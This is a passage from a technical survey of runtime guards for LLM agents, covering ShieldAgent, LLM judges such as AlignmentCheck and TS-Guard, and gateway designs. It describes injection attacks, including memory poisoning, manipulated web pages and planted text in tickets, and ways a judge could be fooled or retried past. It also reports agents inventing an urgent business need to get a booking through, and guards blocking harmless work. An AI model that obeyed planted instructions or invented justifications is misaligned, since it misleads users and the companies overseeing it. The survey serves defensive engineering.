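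A rule of this type can also outweigh a prohibition. If the rule has a weight of 3 and the action violates a prohibition with a weight of 2, then S₁ = 3 and S₀ = 2, and the action scores 0.46 despite the violation. A builder who uses this scoring method should translate "only authorized users can access personal data" as ¬is_authorized → ¬access_personal_data, and keep the threshold at or slightly below zero.

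Physical rules, such as "private data is red data", don't affect the score. They don't mention the action, so each one holds in both worlds or in neither, and cancels out. Chen and colleagues include them to make the guard more robust when it assigns a predicate the wrong value. For the rules to help, the guard would have to treat some predicates as uncertain and calculate their most likely values, but the printed formula treats the values it is given as fixed.

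### Learning the weights

Chen and colleagues give the rules weights because some extracted rules may be inaccurate, and treating them all as absolute would cause many false alarms. ShieldAgent starts with random weights and adjusts them using actions labeled safe (*y* = 1) or unsafe (*y* = −1), from real or simulated data. It minimizes the average of

max(0, −*y* · score)

For a safe action, this loss is positive if the score is negative, so training lowers the weights of the rules that caused the false alarm. For an unsafe action, the loss is positive only if the score is positive. The score can't be positive when rules only forbid and weights aren't negative, so unsafe examples don't change the weights, and a rule that catches a real violation doesn't regain the weight it lost to false alarms. A rule that never causes a false alarm keeps its random starting weight, which doesn't reflect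 the rule's importance.

This follows from the formula as printed, and the software may work differently. Requiring a margin could fix the problem, so that an unsafe action counts as an error unless its score is clearly below zero. Builders can also avoid the problem by setting the weights by hand or by blocking every violation of a rule they trust.

### The benchmark

To test ShieldAgent, Chen and colleagues built ShieldAgent-Bench from recorded runs of a web agent called AWM. The runs take place in six environments: an online shop, a content management system, Reddit, GitLab, a map service and SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer relations. The unsafe runs fall into seven risk categories:

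- access to areas the agent isn't authorized to use
- exposure of private or harmful content
- false or invented information
- failure to follow the user's instructions
- violation of operating rules, such as asking before a sensitive action
- typical errors, such as endless loops
- long-term risks, such as repeated failed logins that lock an account

The researchers caused the violations with two existing attacks. AgentPoison plants misleading examples in the agent's memory, and AdvWeb manipulates elements of the web pages the agent visits. Human annotators reviewed each run's label and the list of rules the run violated.

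The size of the benchmark is unclear. The abstract gives 3,000 pairs of instructions and runs, and the introduction gives 2,000. Another part of the paper gives 3,110 unsafe runs, but the table that breaks the benchmark down by environment splits the same total into 1,555 safe and 1,555 unsafe runs. The paper also describes 960 instructions with one safe and two unsafe runs each, which would make 2,880 runs and matches none of these figures. The project page, Chen, Kang and Li's *Shielding Agents via Verifiable Safety Policy Reasoning*, lists 2,000 instructions. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results needs to know which runs were in the test, though the discrepancies don't show that the results are wrong.

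### Results on recorded runs

Chen and colleagues compared ShieldAgent with three other guards and gave all of them the same policy. "Direct" gives GPT-4o the whole policy and asks for a verdict. "Rule by rule" asks GPT-4o about each rule separately and flags the run if any rule seems violated. *GuardAgent* has a language model write checking code for each request. In the table, the last four columns are averages over the two attacks:

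| Guard | Accuracy, AgentPoison | Accuracy, AdvWeb | False positives | Rule recall | GPT-4o queries | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 73.3% | 75.8% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 |
| Rule by rule | 82.0% | 81.6% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 81.4% | 84.8% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4% | 91.7% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 |

ShieldAgent was the most accurate and had the fewest false alarms. It was weakest on invented information, with 85.5% and 86.7% accuracy, probably because the policy alone doesn't show whether a statement is true.

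The 90.1% rule recall is the share of violated rules that ShieldAgent correctly identified, not the share of unsafe runs it caught. If safe and unsafe runs count equally, as the benchmark's composition suggests, its average accuracy of 91.05% and false positive rate of 4.8% imply that it caught about 87% of unsafe runs. By the same calculation, the direct prompt caught about 56%.

ShieldAgent took 31 seconds per sample for one attack and 34 for the other. Each sample is a whole run, so the delay per action would be shorter, but still far longer than the few milliseconds Praetor's learned profile takes. That delay may be acceptable before a large payment, but it is too long to add before every click.

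### The headline gains

Chen and colleagues report in the abstract that ShieldAgent outperforms earlier methods by 11.3%, with 64.7% fewer queries and 58.2% less time. All three figures match a comparison with the rule-by-rule guard. Average accuracy is 81.8% for that guard and 91.05% for ShieldAgent, a gain of about 9 percentage points, or 11.3% in relative terms. The paper's results section gives 10.2% instead, which matches the relative gain on AgentPoison alone.

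Chen and colleagues call the rule-by-rule guard the best baseline, but GuardAgent was slightly more accurate on average, at 83.1%, and much cheaper. It is therefore the more demanding comparison:

| ShieldAgent compared with | Accuracy | GPT-4o queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule by rule | 9.3 points higher | 64.7% fewer | 58.2% less |
| GuardAgent | 8.0 points higher | 27% fewer | 46% less |

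The query count includes only calls to commercial models, so part of the saving comes from moving work to ShieldAgent's own two models, which aren't counted. The other guards also lacked models trained specifically for guarding, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of such models from the benefit of logical rules.

On three existing benchmarks, ShieldAgent again had the highest accuracy:

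| Benchmark | Direct | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent | False positives, ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-WebAgentBench (company web tasks) | 74.1% | 84.0% | 91.1% | 4.4% |
| VWA-Adv (manipulated text and images) | 90.3% | 89.9% | 94.1% | 3.4% |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 76.9% | 78.4% | 86.9% | 3.9% |

The average gain over GuardAgent is 6.6 points, or about 8% in relative terms. The paper reports 7.4% and the project page 9.4%. The direct prompt does nearly as well on VWA-Adv with a fraction of the resources. These benchmarks originally contained only instructions, so Chen and colleagues had to add the policies and recorded runs themselves, which makes the tests less independent than they look.

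Chen and colleagues describe the numbers in their detailed AgentHarm results as "slightly perturbed" in a caption, alternately up and down by 0.1. Changes this small don't affect any comparison here, but there is no good reason to alter measured results, and the caption is another reason to want an independent test.

### Results with the guard running

Chen and colleagues also let each guard check the web agent step by step and give it feedback. They then measured how many of the successfully completed tasks complied with the policy:

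| Environment | No guard | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent | Still in violation with ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Content management | 53.2% | 61.5% | 68.4% | 31.6% |
| Reddit | 45.9% | 54.8% | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| GitLab | 22.8% | 36.1% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Maps | 67.9% | 74.3% | 80.5% | 19.5% |
| SuiteCRM | 36.0% | 40.6% | 55.9% | 44.1% |

Compliance on GitLab more than doubled, but almost half of the completed tasks still broke the policy. This result is much weaker than the accuracy of about 91% on recorded runs. The two tests measure different things, since a running agent may ignore a warning or break another rule while trying to comply. The test with a running agent is closer to real use.

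Even the improvement is hard to interpret, because the measure leaves out failed tasks. Suppose the agent completes 100 GitLab tasks without a guard, and 23 of them comply with the policy. If a guard makes 55 of the other 77 fail and changes nothing else, 23 of the remaining 45 comply, or 51%. The compliance rate more than doubles, although the agent completes no additional tasks within the policy. Chen and colleagues don't report how many tasks succeeded with each guard, so readers can't tell whether the agent followed the policy on more tasks or just completed fewer tasks overall. They could tell from the share of all tasks that the agent completes within the policy, which Kamath and colleagues measured for Agent-C.

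### Errors in extracted rules

The mistakes in the GitLab example are typical of automatic translation. Yu and colleagues counted such defects when they used an open model with 26 billion parameters to extract rules from two customer-service policies. They found structural defects, where a rule named real tools but could not work as written, in 37% of the 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13% of the 53 for a shop.

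One candidate rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past the first step. Others depended on an argument the tool doesn't have. A leading commercial model made the same kind of mistake in 6 of 91 candidates, so a better model reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. A simple program can find such errors by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments.

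Rules that are well formed but mean the wrong thing are harder to catch. One telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. Yu and colleagues' compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment *while* a bill was overdue. When they replayed old conversations, they found that this rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The mistake is related to the one in ShieldAgent's prompt, where a condition for access became an obligation. Yu and colleagues had earlier found other reversed rules when they let the model phrase rules freely. Those disappeared when they allowed the model only to complete the phrase "block when" and had a program derive the type of rule from the answer.

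Another way to find errors of meaning is to translate each rule back into prose and ask a model whether it means the same as the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests this method on access rules with 650 inserted errors. The better of two models found 94.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct rules, and together the two models missed only 4 errors. Real errors may be subtler than inserted ones, but the method takes little effort and would have a good chance of catching the error in ShieldAgent's prompt. The formula there translates back to "authorized users with a legitimate need must access personal data", which is clearly not what the policy means.

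Translating rules back doesn't reveal missing rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* therefore separates faithfulness (the source supports each rule) from coverage (each requirement has at least one rule representing it). The GitLab deletion rule is faithful, but on its own it covers only a quarter of the sentence.

If a policy's writers never decided what an ambiguous passage means, no translation method can recover its meaning. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes another system for turning policies into rules, recommends that people oversee the extraction when the stakes are high.

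### Errors in the predicates

A correct rule still gives the wrong verdict if the guard evaluates the rule's predicates incorrectly. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of information about dark net markets. Their guard, QuadSentinel, marks the activity as illegal because of the keywords, although reading about a market isn't a crime. A second model then corrects the error and allows the search.

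A guard that evaluates more predicates has more chances to get one wrong. On AgentHarm, QuadSentinel had 2.3% false positives when it updated only the 10% of predicates most relevant to the current step. Updating all of them raised false positives to 7.4% without catching more harmful cases. ShieldAgent's circuits should similarly limit false positives if they stay small.

An attacker will try to cause errors in the other direction. ShieldAgent searches everything the agent has seen, including text from outsiders, so if a web page contains the sentence "the owner has authorized this deletion", ShieldAgent may find it and set `user_authorized` to true. Yu and colleagues accept facts only from fields in the tools' results and from the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. This is safer but works only for predicates that can be checked against those sources.

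ShieldAgent also has to mark every predicate true or false, because it keeps planning checks until each one has a value. If the history doesn't show whether the user is authorized, the correct value is "unknown", and a careful gateway would then block the deletion or ask a person. This is why Yu and colleagues prefer rules that require a fact over rules that forbid a condition. When the evidence is missing, "delete only if the user is authorized" blocks the call, whereas "don't delete if the user is unauthorized" lets it through.

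Better models would probably reduce these errors. ShieldAgent relies on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and two very small models. Much stronger ones are now available. But the direct prompt and GuardAgent would improve as well, so we can't tell from the 2025 tests whether ShieldAgent would keep its lead.

### Later tests and alternatives

QuadSentinel is the later system most comparable to ShieldAgent. ShieldAgent searches the history again for each check, whereas QuadSentinel stores the current value of every predicate and updates only those that seem relevant. QuadSentinel also checks messages between agents, while ShieldAgent checks only actions. Yang and colleagues report that QuadSentinel was 93.6% accurate on ST-WebAgentBench, compared with 91.1% for ShieldAgent, and had lower false positive rates on both benchmarks they used.

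However, the QuadSentinel paper's accuracy and false positive figures for ShieldAgent and GuardAgent on ST-WebAgentBench are identical to those in the ShieldAgent paper, so they seem to have been copied rather than measured again. On AgentHarm, the guards also protected different agents. The comparison therefore doesn't independently confirm ShieldAgent's accuracy, and it is weak evidence that QuadSentinel is better.

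The costs on AgentHarm are new information. The unguarded agent used 3.9 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and took 10,699 seconds:

| Guard | Extra tokens | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| QuadSentinel | 3.7 million | 3,550 seconds |
| ShieldAgent | 7.3 million | 6,640 seconds |
| GuardAgent | 10.4 million | 13,302 seconds |

ShieldAgent thus used almost twice as many tokens as the agent it was guarding and made the work take 62% longer.

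Some results reported for ShieldAgent are about a different system with the same name, not Chen and colleagues' guard. *AgentAuditor* (2025) tests a ShieldAgent made by training Qwen-2.5-7B to judge whether an agent's behavior is safe, and disputes the developers' claim of 91.5% accuracy. *StepGuard* (2026) avoids the confusion by listing a model called "ShieldAgent-THU".

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) introduces PolicyGuardBench, a larger benchmark for the same task, with about 60,000 pairs of a policy and an agent's run. It includes cumulative violations, such as a shopping agent whose purchases together exceed $200. In one test, the guard receives only the beginning of a run, as a gateway would.

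In NOMOS, by contrast, a language model helps write the rules but doesn't check them. The human builder prepares a fixed list of predicates that a program can compute, and the compiler connects each policy clause to these predicates and to the tools. The share of data-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on simulated airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. The airline agent also made fewer data-changing calls, 116 instead of 353, but it didn't complete fewer tasks.

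The rules can block many harmless tasks when those tasks depend on information the agent finds along the way. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one automatic repair to the rules stopped all the remaining attacks that had led to a harmful call, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Yu and colleagues did not compare NOMOS with ShieldAgent. ShieldAgent can handle predicates that need interpretation, such as whether a document is confidential, while NOMOS can only check facts that a program can look up.

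A policy written before deployment can't anticipate every risk, so in *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) a language model proposes changes to the rules after the guard makes mistakes. A program rejects any change that would make two rules give opposite verdicts on the same event, whereas ShieldAgent would use the rules' weights to decide between them. A new rule affects verdicts only once enough evidence supports it, and stops affecting them if later feedback contradicts it. The guarantees don't cover the first step, in which a language model turns each event into a structured record.

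## Using a language model to judge each action

A developer can ask a language model directly whether a tool call is acceptable, without breaking the verdict down into predicates, rules and weights as ShieldAgent does. The model receives the user's request, the policy in plain words, some of the session's history and the proposed call, and it returns a verdict, usually with a reason. Developers call a model in this role a judge, and it is the simplest kind of shield model.

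### One refund, three verdicts

Suppose the customer-service agent proposes an $80 refund for a lost parcel, and the policy allows one refund per order. The sensible verdict depends on how much the judge reads:

| The judge reads | What this shows | Sensible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The policy and the call | The amount is normal, and there is no sign of an earlier refund | Allow |
| Also the agent's earlier calls | The agent has already called `issue_refund` for this order | Block |
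| Also the results of those calls | The first payment failed | Allow |

In the first row, the judge is a per-call filter, so it can't tell whether the agent has already paid.

The third row has the best verdict but adds a new risk. The results of earlier calls include the ticket, which the customer wrote. If the ticket claims that a manager has approved a second refund, that claim becomes part of the judge's input and may affect its verdict.

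### Code, supplied policies and the user's goal

GuardAgent, which Chen and colleagues compared with ShieldAgent, uses a language model to turn a request for protection, such as "no refunds to unverified customers", into code, then runs the code to get a verdict. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) object in *ToolSafe* that people have to specify GuardAgent's rules by hand, which limits it to situations those people foresaw.

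DynaGuard takes the policy as part of its input, so a company can change a rule without retraining the model. Kamath and colleagues compared it with Agent-C. In their tests, DynaGuard improved compliance, but one agent completed fewer tasks within the policy when using it.

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, uses a language model to judge only whether the agent's latest action serves the user's request. It uses no company policy. The judge reads the request, the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls (up to a fixed length), and the proposed action with the agent's reasons for it. Chennabasappa and colleagues leave out the tools' results so that text planted in them can't reach the judge directly. The prompt tells the judge to give the agent the benefit of the doubt and flag only actions clearly unrelated to the request.

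In one recorded session, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The judge approved the visit to the first site. The agent then opened a site that the user hadn't mentioned, and the judge flagged it. The two verdicts took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds.

On Meta's own benchmark of hijacked agents, AlignmentCheck caught over 83% of the attacks with Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, and its false positive rate was 2.5%. Smaller models raised many more false alarms. Chennabasappa and colleagues also ran it on recorded AgentDojo sessions from ten different models, alone and together with their prompt filter, PromptGuard 2:

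| Check | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

The drop from 47.7% to 43.1% means AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged about one in ten of the harmless tasks that the agents had completed. The attack figures are probably too favorable. Chennabasappa and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the check flagged the session at any point, possibly after the harmful call. All the attacks also used the same style of planted instruction.

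Because AlignmentCheck compares actions only with the user's request, it can't protect the company from the user. If a customer with a $149 order demands a $10,000 refund, issuing it matches the request and so passes the check.

### TS-Guard

Mou and colleagues trained a judge specifically for tool calls. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the tool descriptions, the proposed call and the whole history, including the tools' results. It writes a short analysis and then answers three questions:

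1. Is the user's request harmful?
2. Is the proposed call linked to a planted instruction?
3. Is the call safe, controversial or unsafe?

The training data consisted of 2,193 labeled steps from agent sessions. About 70% came from three of the ten domains in Agent Security Bench, and the rest came from AgentAlign, a dataset for training agents to refuse harmful requests. Mou and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and had it write 16 answers for each step. Each answer earned a reward:

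reward = 1 − (number of questions answered wrongly) / 3

A response that got the first question and the safety rating right but missed the planted instruction earned 2/3. Training then made responses that scored above their group's average more likely. Rewarding all three answers produced fewer false positives than rewarding the safety rating alone.

The test had 7,188 steps from three benchmarks. In the main results, Mou and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. They report accuracy and recall, and the shares of harmless steps flagged in this table follow from those figures and the number of steps in each set:

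| Test set | Unsafe steps caught, GPT-4o | Unsafe steps caught, TS-Guard | Harmless steps flagged, GPT-4o | Harmless steps flagged, TS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm (harmful user requests) | 96% | 97% | 78% | 46% |
| Agent Security Bench (injections, often with attack tools) | 60% | 94% | 29% | 4% |
| AgentDojo (injections that misuse ordinary tools) | 100% | 89% | 62% | 7% |

GPT-4o flagged every unsafe step on AgentDojo, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones. Mou and colleagues found that a planted instruction anywhere in the history can lead a judge to flag the next call, even if it is harmless. For the customer-service agent, a sentence planted in a ticket could block a refund the customer is owed.

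Models trained to moderate chat made the opposite error, missing most of the unsafe steps on AgentDojo. Llama Guard 3 caught 22% of them and Qwen3Guard caught less than 2%. These models look for harmful content, but the text of an email to an attacker can look harmless.

TS-Guard got its best result on Agent Security Bench, the benchmark closest to its training data. The test used the seven domains left out of training, but the attacks in that benchmark follow fixed schemas. AgentDojo is better evidence of how TS-Guard handles unfamiliar agents. On AgentHarm, TS-Guard would block 46% of harmless steps, which makes it unusable as a gateway there. That set has only 206 harmless steps, so the exact figure is uncertain, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

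### What to do with the middle rating

Mou and colleagues also scored the judges with "controversial" counted as safe. None of the AgentDojo steps carries that label, so on this set the change affects only how the judge's own middle rating counts. It makes a large difference:

| Judge | Gateway's response to "controversial" | Unsafe steps caught | Harmless steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Block | 100% | 62% |
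| GPT-4o | Allow | 99% | 21% |
| TS-Guard | Block | 89% | 7% |
| TS-Guard | Allow | 53% | 1% |

With the more lenient scoring, TS-Guard had a lower F1 score than GPT-4o on both AgentDojo and AgentHarm. F1 combines the share of unsafe steps a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A builder who blocks only the calls TS-Guard rates "unsafe" would miss almost half of these attacks.

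The gateway could also send controversial calls to a person. On the AgentDojo steps, that person would have reviewed about 130 unsafe calls and 60 harmless ones, which is a reasonable use of their time if attacks are that common. In ordinary use, attacks are much rarer, so nearly all the calls the person reviewed would be harmless.

A better judge doesn't guarantee a better agent either. Mou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with TS-Guard as the judge in LlamaFirewall and tested it with direct injections from Agent Security Bench. Attack success against a GPT-4o agent fell from 33% to 5.5%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 10.8% to 2.8%, because LlamaFirewall ends the session at the first alarm. Their alternative, TS-Flow, returns the judge's analysis to the agent so that it can continue.

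### Google's semantic governance policies

Google offers a judge as a cloud service, currently in preview. According to its description, a call must pass two checks. The first compares the call with what the user asked for. If a user wants a calendar summary and the agent tries to send an email, the call fails. The second compares the call with the company's rules, which administrators write in plain English. One sample rule forbids automated refunds above $75, so the judge should reject a refund of $89 even if the customer asks for it. The second check covers the case that AlignmentCheck can't handle.

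For both checks, the judge reads the user's prompt, the chat history, the company's rules, the list of tools and the proposed calls. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes the rules as a way to prevent unsafe combinations of tools. A judge needs the history to do this.

Google's gateway intercepts the model's response before it reaches the agent's code, so the check happens slightly before dispatch. If the judge denies a call, the gateway replaces the response with a denial message, and the agent's code never receives the call.

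Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* retells Google's example of a finance team's agent. Before the earnings release, the agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester’s seniority." The judge handles three calls:

- An email to the company's controller passes.
- An email to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address, breaks the rule.
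- A planning document contains hidden text that tells the agent to delete draft forecasts. No company rule mentions this, but the deletion fails the first check because the user didn't ask for it.

The judge in this example needs the correct date of the earnings release. Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat advises putting such facts in the agent's system instructions. If the release moves and nobody updates the instructions, the judge will apply the rule using the old date.

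The service doesn't check streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, an agent must call its model without streaming, and a streamed call produces either no verdict or an error. A developer who turns on streaming to make the agent feel faster could therefore disable the check by accident.

### What judges do better than fixed rules

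A judge can apply a policy as written. Nobody has to turn the rule about earnings into predicates, so the reversed and unworkable rules that Yu and colleagues found in automatic translations can't arise in the same way. A judge can also read free text. A refund may depend on whether a customer's message describes a lost parcel or a late one, and a range check on the call's arguments can't tell the two apart.

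This advantage is smaller than it first appears because the judge still has to interpret the rule for every call. Google Cloud warns that phrasing affects its judge's verdicts, and tells administrators to state exact limits, avoid weak wording such as "try to avoid", and keep rules for the whole agent from contradicting rules for single tools. A careful administrator therefore does some of the same work as a person who writes formal rules. However, the administrator has to check the judge's verdicts to find a misreading, whereas a mistake in a formal rule can be found by reading the rule.

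The other main argument for judges is that they can handle cases nobody foresaw, such as the deleted forecasts. The AgentDojo results support this, since TS-Guard caught 89% of unsafe steps from that benchmark without having trained on it. A list of forbidden actions would have to name each unsafe action in advance. Praetor, the behavioral firewall, can also block unforeseen attacks, but it blocks unforeseen legitimate work too. A judge that reads the request may be able to tell the two apart.

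### Variable verdicts, cost and planted text

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Sehrawat warns that verdicts "may vary" for this reason, Help Net Security reports. Google gives no figure for how often this happens. Even occasional variation matters if the agent can retry a blocked call. If a forbidden call passed 5% of the time and attempts were independent, an agent that tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting the call through at least once.

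Google offers a dry run mode, which logs verdicts without blocking anything, so that administrators can correct the rules before enforcing them. A gateway can also store its verdict on a call and reuse it when the agent repeats the call in the same circumstances. Neither measure makes the judge predictable for new calls. Changing the model behind the judge can also alter its verdicts, even if the rules stay the same.

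Judges are also slow and use a lot of compute. TS-Guard took 1.36 seconds per step and GPT-4o took 1.98, while Praetor needs about two milliseconds. In a sample log from Google Cloud, a verdict on one refund used 1,859 tokens, almost all of them input. If the judge rereads the whole history at each call and each step adds *s* tokens, it reads a total of *s* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* calls. With 300 tokens per step, that is 16,500 tokens for ten calls and about 140,000 for thirty.

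AlignmentCheck avoids this growth by cutting the history to a fixed length, but this drops early steps, as Praetor's window does. A smaller model also needs less compute, but Chennabasappa and colleagues found that small general-purpose models blocked too much harmless work. TS-Guard's results suggest that training can partly make up for a model's small size.

More elaborate reasoning doesn't necessarily improve accuracy enough to justify the extra time. Mou and colleagues tested AGrail, a guard that has GPT-4o work through safety checklists. It took 8.75 seconds per step, and its F1 score was only about one point higher than that of GPT-4o with a single prompt.

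The most serious objection is that an attacker may be able to manipulate the judge, which, unlike a fixed limit on refunds, reads text that outsiders have written. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that an injection could target the agent and AlignmentCheck together. They keep tool results out of the judge's input and scan the rest with PromptGuard. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the judge still reads the agent's reasoning, which often repeats text the agent has read.

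Leaving out tool results can also deprive the judge of information it needs. AlignmentCheck could not see that the first $80 payment had failed, which is the fact that justifies the second. TS-Guard can see the failed payment, but it also sees everything an attacker has planted. Which choice is safer depends on how often the judge needs a tool's result to reach the right verdict. A compromise is to pass the judge only the fields that an outsider can't write, such as the payment status, and leave out the text of the ticket.

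The published error rates provide little evidence about this danger because the attacks in both papers target the agent, not the judge. The rates measure how well a judge recognizes an agent that has been misled, but an attacker who knows about the judge would write the planted text differently.

### Fixed rules first, a judge for the rest

Many checks don't need a judge. Google's sample rule against refunds above $75 only requires comparing two numbers, which ordinary code does exactly and with very little computation. Google's demonstration agent for customer returns uses code to enforce its transaction limit. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a customer with a $149 order telling that agent to refund $10,000. The request fails however persuasive it is, because fixed checks outside the model enforce the limit.

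A mixed design sends a call to the judge only when fixed rules can't settle it. Yang's AgentTrust works this way, and so does Policy Guardian, which checks the commands and file edits of Google's Gemini assistant. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, routine operations pass through a fast set of rules, while a judge evaluates unclear or riskier commands against the user's request and the session's history. Policy Guardian can then block the command, ask the user or suggest a safer approach to the agent.

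A second component, the Action Safety Agent, covers actions on websites and in connected apps. Just before an action that would change something, it compares the exact details of the action with the user's request and the steps so far. If the action has real-world impact, it asks the user to confirm, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that site. Google gives no error rates for either component, so the description is evidence of how a large company arranges these checks but not of how well they work.

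For the customer-service agent, the division could look like this:

| Call | Who decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refund larger than the order | Code | Block |
| `read_ticket` for a ticket assigned to the agent | Code | Allow |
| Refund within the limits, for a reason given in free text | Judge | Allow, block or ask a person |

The saving depends on how many calls reach the judge. If code settles 90% of calls in 2 milliseconds each and a judge takes 1.36 seconds on each of the others, the average delay is about 0.14 seconds. A 90% share is plausible for some work. CodeShield, the part of LlamaFirewall that scans code written by agents, has two layers, and the quicker one settles about 90% of inputs at Meta. Both layers use conventional program analysis, however, so the share could be very different for a gateway that handles refunds. The calls left for the judge are also the hardest, and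 its error rate on them may be higher than on a benchmark that includes easy calls.

Whether the judge can overrule a block by the fixed rules matters as much as the order of the checks. If it can, planted text that fools the judge also defeats the rules. If it can only block calls that the rules would permit, an attacker who fools it is still limited to those calls. The fast path needs equal care, because calls that the rules approve skip the judge. For example, a rule that approves every email to the customer on the ticket would also approve an email that contains another customer's address.

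## Telling a blocked agent what to do next

When a gateway blocks a call, the agent still has a task to finish. If the customer-service agent tries to pay a refund before verifying the customer, a useful gateway stops the payment and gets the agent to call `verify_identity`. If the gateway only blocks the call, the agent has to work out the next step itself, and agents often fail to do so.

### How agents react to a refusal

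Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) describe several such failures in *MENTOR*. Their shield, also called MENTOR, suggests a next call, so they had a reason to look for cases where other guards get stuck.

In one case, an agent was trying to book an economy flight when DynaGuard, the language model that judges calls against a written policy, blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups. Its stated reason was that the agent first needed the user's confirmation, which the manual requires only for some actions. The agent repeated the same three lookups until it ran out of steps. DynaGuard receives the calls that ran but not the ones it blocked, so it kept returning the same explanation. Adding blocked calls to DynaGuard's input would at least reveal the loop.

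In another case, a user asked for business class on a 90-minute flight. The manual allows this only for an urgent business need, and the user had mentioned none, so the agent should have booked economy. A hand-written rule of the kind AgentSpec uses blocked the business class request in 13 of 20 runs but included no alternative. In 5 runs, the agent booked no flight.

Agents without a guard failed differently. The booking tool itself rejected business class, and its error message gave an urgent business need as the requirement. The message showed the agents which claim to make, and they often invented such a need even though no attacker was involved.

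### Possible responses

Suppose the customer-service agent has proposed a refund for an unverified customer. The gateway can respond in several ways:

| Response | What the agent receives | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Nothing, because the session ends | The agent can do no further harm | The customer's legitimate request fails too |
| Bare refusal | "Blocked" | It reveals little | The agent repeats the call or gives up |
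| Refusal with a reason | "This customer is unverified" | The agent can correct itself | The agent invents the missing fact |
| Refusal with a suggested call | A `verify_identity` call for this customer | The agent doesn't have to find the next step | A wrong suggestion misleads the agent |
| Human approval | A person's decision, after a wait | The person can consider facts outside the policy | It takes time, and the person may approve too readily |

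Human approval is a poor use of time when the agent has only skipped a step, because software can identify the missing step and report it to the agent. Approval makes more sense when no permitted call would complete the task, or when the policy does not specify whether to allow the call.

A gateway can also change the call. *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response*, a workshop paper on agents that handle IT failures, proposes a gate that can block a call, escalate it or rewrite it, for example as a dry run. A dry run of a refund could return the amount and the recipient without moving any money. The gateway would have to make clear that no payment took place, or the agent might tell the customer the money is on its way.

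### Feedback instead of ending the session

With TS-Guard as the judge in both cases, Mou and colleagues compared LlamaFirewall, which aborts the session, with TS-Flow, which gives the agent the judge's analysis before the call runs. These are the results for an agent running on GPT-4o:

| Test | Measure | No guard | Abort | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Attack success | 56.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
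| | User tasks completed | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| Agent Security Bench, direct injection | Attack success | 82.3% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| | User tasks completed | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| Agent Security Bench, indirect injection | Attack success | 80.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| | User tasks completed | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |

Feedback stopped almost as many attacks as aborting did, and the agent completed more tasks. On AgentDojo, the agent completed more tasks with feedback than without a guard. An injected instruction draws an agent away from the user's task, and feedback can bring it back.

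Averaged over these three tests and the same three with a smaller agent model, feedback lowered attack success by 65 percentage points and raised task completion by 7. Mou and colleagues report the gain in task completion as about 10%. The benefit also depends on the judge. When the judge was Safiron, a guard model designed to check plans, 62% of direct injections still succeeded against the GPT-4o agent.

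The amount of feedback the agent received made a large difference. With indirect injections against the smaller agent, attack success was 86.5% without a guard, 26.0% when the agent received only the safety rating, and 7.0% when it received the whole analysis. If the system had withheld every flagged call, the explanation should have mattered much less, because only calls that the judge failed to flag could have caused harm. The drop from 26.0% to 7.0% therefore suggests that the agent sometimes went ahead despite a warning. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents don't always take the feedback into account. A safer design would withhold flagged calls and still give the agent the analysis.

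### Shields in reinforcement learning

The idea of correcting an agent only when necessary is older than LLM agents. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and some trials can be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a shield, a component that enforces a formal safety rule and otherwise leaves the learner alone.

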